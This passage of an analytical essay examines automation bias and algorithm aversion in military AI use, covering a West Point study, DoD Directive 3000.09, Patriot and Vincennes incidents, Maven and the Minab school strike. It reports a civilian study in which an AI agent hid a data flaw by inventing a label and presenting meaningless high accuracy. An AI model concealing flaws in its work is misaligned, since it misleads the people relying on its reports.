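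The paper also reports automation bias as 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These figures come from a statistical model that covers only the trials in which the AI was wrong. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all trials with AI advice, apparently including those in which the AI was right and automation bias could not occur. About half of the advice was wrong, so the model's figures are roughly twice as high. For the public, 143 errors are 9.0% of the 1,592 trials with advice and 18% of the roughly 796 in which that advice was wrong.

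The 18.2% figure understates how often people gave way when wrong advice contradicted them, because it includes cases where their first answer was already wrong and the advice agreed with it. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice, where the public got 52% right and the cadets 77%, the public switched in about a third of the cases in which wrong advice contradicted a correct answer, and the cadets in about a tenth. On this rough estimate, the gap between the groups is larger than in the published figures.

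A more serious problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion seem to include many trials in which the correct advice agreed with the participant's first answer. The table shows why, using the same practice scores.

| In every 100 trials with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | about 50 | about 50 |
| The AI was right and contradicted the first answer | about 24 | about 12 |
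| Counted as aversion | 45 | 44 |

A cadet can reject correct advice only if it contradicts the cadet's first answer, which should have happened in about 12 of 100 trials. Most of the 44 must therefore be trials in which the cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the same answer. First answers may have been less accurate under time pressure than during practice, but even pure guessing would produce only about 25 such contradictions.

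These figures do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusions that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both. The cadets may have been more or less willing than the public to accept a correction. To find out, the researchers would need to count only the trials in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer.

### Whether training explains the difference

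Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as an effect of training. Horowitz told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", but said the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The paper is more cautious than the headline and includes the caveat that the study cannot prove that training made the difference.

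The most direct evidence gives little sign that AI education reduces automation bias. The cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background (0.41 against 0.25) and nearly twice as high on AI knowledge. But AI background did not predict automation bias in the statistical model (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116), so people with more of it did not make detectably fewer errors than otherwise similar people. Being a cadet did predict automation bias, even after the model accounted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex.

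This does not rule out an effect of AI knowledge. The model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed the kind of curve that Horowitz and Kahn proposed. West Point may also teach habits, such as checking a recommendation before acting on it, that a short AI quiz would not measure.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. Someone who can see that an aeroplane has a hostile tail shape has little reason to believe an algorithm that calls it friendly. Practice scores did not predict automation bias in the model either, but the model would probably miss such an effect for two reasons. Five two-way questions measure skill poorly, since someone who guesses has a 50% chance of getting at least three right. Skilled people also had more chances to make the error, because wrong advice contradicts only correct first answers, and this could hide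 much of the protection that skill gave them each time.

The public's low practice scores may also reflect a lack of effort. The public averaged 52% on clear pictures with no time limit, barely better than guessing. A person who clicked at random would start with the right answer half the time and switch away from it in half of those trials, and so would appear to follow wrong advice in 25% of the trials that offered it. Some of the public's apparent automation bias could therefore have come from people who hardly looked at the advice.

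The surveys were also three years apart. The public took part in 2022, and by 2025 many young adults had used chatbots and seen them give wrong answers in a confident tone. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding had not changed much, and that the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge. Both may be true, but a student who has found a made-up reference in a chatbot's output could still be more suspicious of an algorithm's answer.

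The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended a selective American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. Nobody tested the cadets before they arrived at West Point. A better test of training would randomly assign cadets to take an AI course either before or after the aircraft task. The Australian cadets and Israeli personnel in other experiments also resisted machine advice in some ways, but those experiments did not isolate the effect of training either.

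### Expertise in the task itself

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a civilian study, shows how knowing a task can affect what people delegate. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals spend half an hour using the same AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left.

Without intervention, the agent tended to hide this problem. It invented a label for "left the company" from some of the data, then used the same data to predict that label, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this flaw.

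People with less data-science expertise more often handed important decisions to the agent and struggled to judge the results. Experts more often split the work into parts, questioned the agent's assumptions and reviewed its output. Those who delegated more finished more of the assignment but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Ma and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses to test, which is reasonable for a study of 20 people.

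An analyst with a long list of possible targets faces a similar choice between letting software label them all and checking each one carefully, which might leave half the list unexamined. Expertise should help the analyst notice a bad label, but it may also slow them down. A commander who counts only completed identifications would then rate the expert as worse.

Expertise does not protect people from every kind of error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation when reading mammograms. But it also cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make errors of omission, where they failed to act because the machine gave no warning. Perhaps years of working with reliable alarms had taught them to assume nothing was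 wrong unless an alarm sounded.

Someone looking for weapons can make the same error by ignoring a boat because the software has not flagged it. The West Point experiment could not detect this because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets' resistance to wrong advice therefore does not show whether they would notice a threat the software had missed.

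## Who decides what is delegated in real operations

Operators on duty often have less choice about what to delegate than participants in an experiment, who can usually decide how much to hand over, or at least whether to accept the machine's answer. By the time an aircraft crew finds a suspicious boat, designers have decided whether the software can label it, a commander has decided which automatic settings the crew may use, and the rules of engagement have set the conditions for firing. The crew can still check a label, reject it or ask for a closer look, if they have time.

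*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. This is broadly right for software and displays, although commanders can still change settings, staffing and training. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several military accidents to early choices. It describes how the US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

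### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may first find, track, identify and rank possible targets. A weapon can therefore still count as semi-autonomous when a machine does all the identification and the operator picks targets from the machine's labelled list.

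Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive also requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training.

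The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons does not define "appropriate levels" of human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. Some flexibility makes sense because a crew facing a missile has far less time than an analyst choosing a building to strike, but the ambiguity makes it hard to judge when an operator has had too little say. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

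The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. This excludes an unarmed aircraft that films a boat's deck, and presumably most software that recommends targets but does not fire. The directive would still cover an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that someone fired based on that footage or recommendation.

### How Patriot crews came to trust the automatic setting

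Organisations with similar equipment can give operators very different roles. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 Georgetown University study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships. The table shows Patriot's settings, and Aegis has close equivalents.

| Setting | Who identifies the object | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
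| Manual identification | Operator | Operator |
| Automatic identification | Machine | Operator |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Machine, which also ranks threats | Operator |
| Automatic engagement | Machine | Machine |

The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and taught them that the equipment could fail. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said Army training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it.

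In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Breaking Defense reports that the aircraft were a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and that there were only 11 Patriot launches in total. After the first loss, the Army introduced safety measures to put humans firmly in control, but they did not prevent the second.

The default suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced mostly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software caught all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 missile labels would still be wrong.

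Keeping a human in the decision did not prevent all of the incidents. In some, according to CSET, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong label. That is automation bias, but much of the responsibility lies with the Army, which chose the default and the training. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including problems with the displays, software and operating philosophy.

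### Accurate data and a wrong label on the USS Vincennes

In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. People often contrast this case with Patriot, saying the Vincennes crew overrode a machine that was right. CSET writes that the ship's Aegis system identified the plane as civilian, and Kahn and colleagues add that the crew rejected this output. The Stanley Center writes instead that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much.

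The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the sensor data were accurate, but noted that people still had to identify the type of aircraft. Aegis correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but did not show that it was an airliner.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that fighters also used. A crew member picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14s and labelled the airliner an F-14. The operator had to move the receiver's search window by hand to follow a plane in flight, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

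Another crew member then reported several times that the plane was descending, although the console data showed it climbing. The senior air-defence officer could have checked this on the console in front of them but passed the report to the captain, and later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision. Medical advisers suggested that stress and fatigue had led the crew member to misread the data in a way that fitted the attack everyone expected.

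The officers relied on a colleague and never looked at the machine's altitude reading. They didn't consider the reading and reject it, so the case isn't a clear example of algorithm aversion. It is still a useful contrast with Patriot, where crews acted on a machine's wrong label, because here accurate machine data did not influence the decision.

Earlier choices also mattered in this case. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time. The captain had moved the most experienced air-defence officer to a seat nearby, which left a less experienced officer coordinating the team and removed a check on its reports. The plane's first label was "unidentified assumed hostile", and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the crew would probably have acted the same way if the plane had kept that label.

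Crowe concluded that the captain had acted reasonably on the information available and that Iran bore the main responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. General George Crist, the regional commander, also supported the captain's decision but thought the last false report of a descent may have been pivotal. The Pentagon disciplined nobody and planned changes to the displays.

### Maven and the school in Minab

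The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by Palantir, grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that when the US military used Maven in 2026, the system combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, suggested which unit should strike each target, and generated plans of attack.

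Kahn and colleagues report that an Army unit had earlier used Maven to match, with 20 people, a targeting operation that once needed more than 2,000. In a hypothetical 12-hour shift with 1,000 targets, 2,000 people could spend 24 person-hours checking each target, while 20 people could spend about 14 person-minutes. A commander who cuts staff this far limits how closely people can check each target, even if a human must approve every strike. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

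On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and later accounts put the number of children killed at about 120. The school was easy to find. Air Force Times notes that it had its own website, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

The causes are much less certain, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Most of what follows comes from officials who spoke to the press.

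凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, gives the fullest account of the US errors that led to the strike on an Iranian primary school. The site had once been military, and an analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes a missed note and unconnected systems, citing the Los Angeles Times. The two accounts may rely on the same officials, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

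The main dispute is over AI's role in the Iran school strike. Pentagon investigators reportedly blamed over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old images. Officials said some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

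These accounts are compatible. If staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence and it was not built to do so, they had delegated a check that nobody was making. Operators could then err by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the intelligence was current, even if they never accepted a wrong warning or rejected a right one. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Palantir has since changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes recommendations. That would help only if the software can access the notes that contradict the target list.

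The role of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, is also in dispute. The Decoder reports that Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online reports in *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* that, contrary to early reports, a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

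Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the United States never targets civilians. Central Command, which ran the operation, declined to comment during the investigation. By 20 September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

### A false report and a disputed target list

Keating also recounts a CNN report of 18 September about a Chinese ship. During the war, US forces prepared to board it because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's sources said the intelligence report was "entirely false", an analyst had used AI to produce it, and military planes were already in the air when someone found the error. One source believed the incident had almost started a war.

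The published facts do not establish that this was automation bias, though Keating calls it an apparent textbook example. CNN did not explain how the analyst used AI or how anyone discovered the mistake. The analyst may have trusted a wrong answer, misread a correct one or asked a poor question. The officers planning the boarding seem to have received a finished report, and officers who do not know that software produced a claim cannot adjust how much they rely on it.

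Accounts of Lavender, the system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas, conflict more directly. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its targets, despite evidence that as many as 10% were errors. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that reviews lasted only seconds, and write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The Israeli military told *The Guardian* in 2024 that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives and that its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine targets independently.

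Outsiders cannot determine who decides what is delegated in real operations without records of the reviews. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) notes that the precise role of these systems in a particular use of force is hard to establish without privileged access.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the key decision was the choice of confidence threshold, which came before any officer opened a file. Suppose software accurately gives 1,000 people a 95% chance of being fighters and another 1,000 a 70% chance. A 90% threshold puts about 50 people who are not fighters on the target list, and lowering it to 70% adds about 300 more. Longer reviews might remove some of them, but an officer ordered to accept 70% confidence has little basis for rejecting a typical case.

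### Supervising an aircraft that can surprise its pilot

Field trials show that an agent is hard to supervise even when it has no role in choosing targets. Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet designed to work with crewed fighters. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) compares the work to being a dog handler.

On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the agent's software only had to hold an altitude and speed within a marked area. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. An expert on the system was on call throughout, which won't be true in combat.

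The reason to use such an agent is that it may find solutions the pilot would not think of, so Search does not conclude that pilots should stop every surprising manoeuvre. But existing manuals do not explain how to tell a clever manoeuvre from a fault. Search proposes a manual that rates each task by how hard it is for the agent, with simulator results showing where the agent is reliable. The Georgia Tech document had a similar purpose, but the agent it described followed a few fixed rules that a reader could in principle learn.

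This idea is in some tension with Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to work as anticipated. One way to reconcile them is to fix the limits, such as the area, time and permitted targets, and let the agent choose how to fly within them. Search expects target selection and the use of weapons to remain with humans.

The number of agents one person can supervise depends heavily on the task. Search gives the number as one for landing an aircraft with a joystick, but potentially hundreds for managing patrols in fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage only one command every five minutes, and so has to delegate a great deal, whatever they think of the agent.

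The Air Force is also testing AI support for officers who direct many units at once. Air Force Materiel Command's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) describes a series of experiments with Canada and the United Kingdom to test whether AI can improve decisions, efficiency and cooperation between allied forces.

### What the experiments leave out

Most experiments give one rested person a machine and a short task; a round of the Georgia Tech game lasted four minutes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to support the same conclusion, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved, but a label on a screen could easily have been one more source that seemed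 to agree. An exhausted operator might rely on that label or, as on the Vincennes, fail to look at the screen at all.

The studies also leave out rank. Participants rarely have a superior who has chosen the setting or a trusted junior colleague shouting a warning. The Israeli personnel who hesitated over software's strike recommendations could refuse them without having to explain themselves to a commander.

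Some experiments impose time limits of a few seconds, but time pressure is only part of operational tempo. The captain of the Vincennes was also dealing with gunboats, a jammed gun and a helicopter that had come under fire. Supervisors can lose track of an automated system even in a quiet simulator, and these distractions would probably make that worse.

Experiments are also too short to show the effects of months of use. Even the satellite task, which ran over four days, gave participants a different version of the system each day. Patriot crews used equipment that had been well regarded for a decade. Such an operator may barely change their opinion of the equipment after one error, or may stop checking it long before an error occurs.

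An enemy's deception is probably the hardest feature of real operations to reproduce in experiments. Researchers usually plant a machine's errors at random or according to a plan, but an enemy tries to cause errors where they will do the most damage. If fighters discover that software labels a rifle wrapped in cloth as a tool, they will wrap their rifles. An operator who has learned from months of routine patrols that the label "unarmed" is right 95% of the time would then trust it most when it was least reliable.

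Records from fielded systems could fill some of these gaps. In 1988, investigators used the Vincennes's data tapes to compare the crew's reports with their console displays second by second. Similar records from a targeting system could show how long each reviewer spent on a target, which images they opened and how often they rejected a recommendation.
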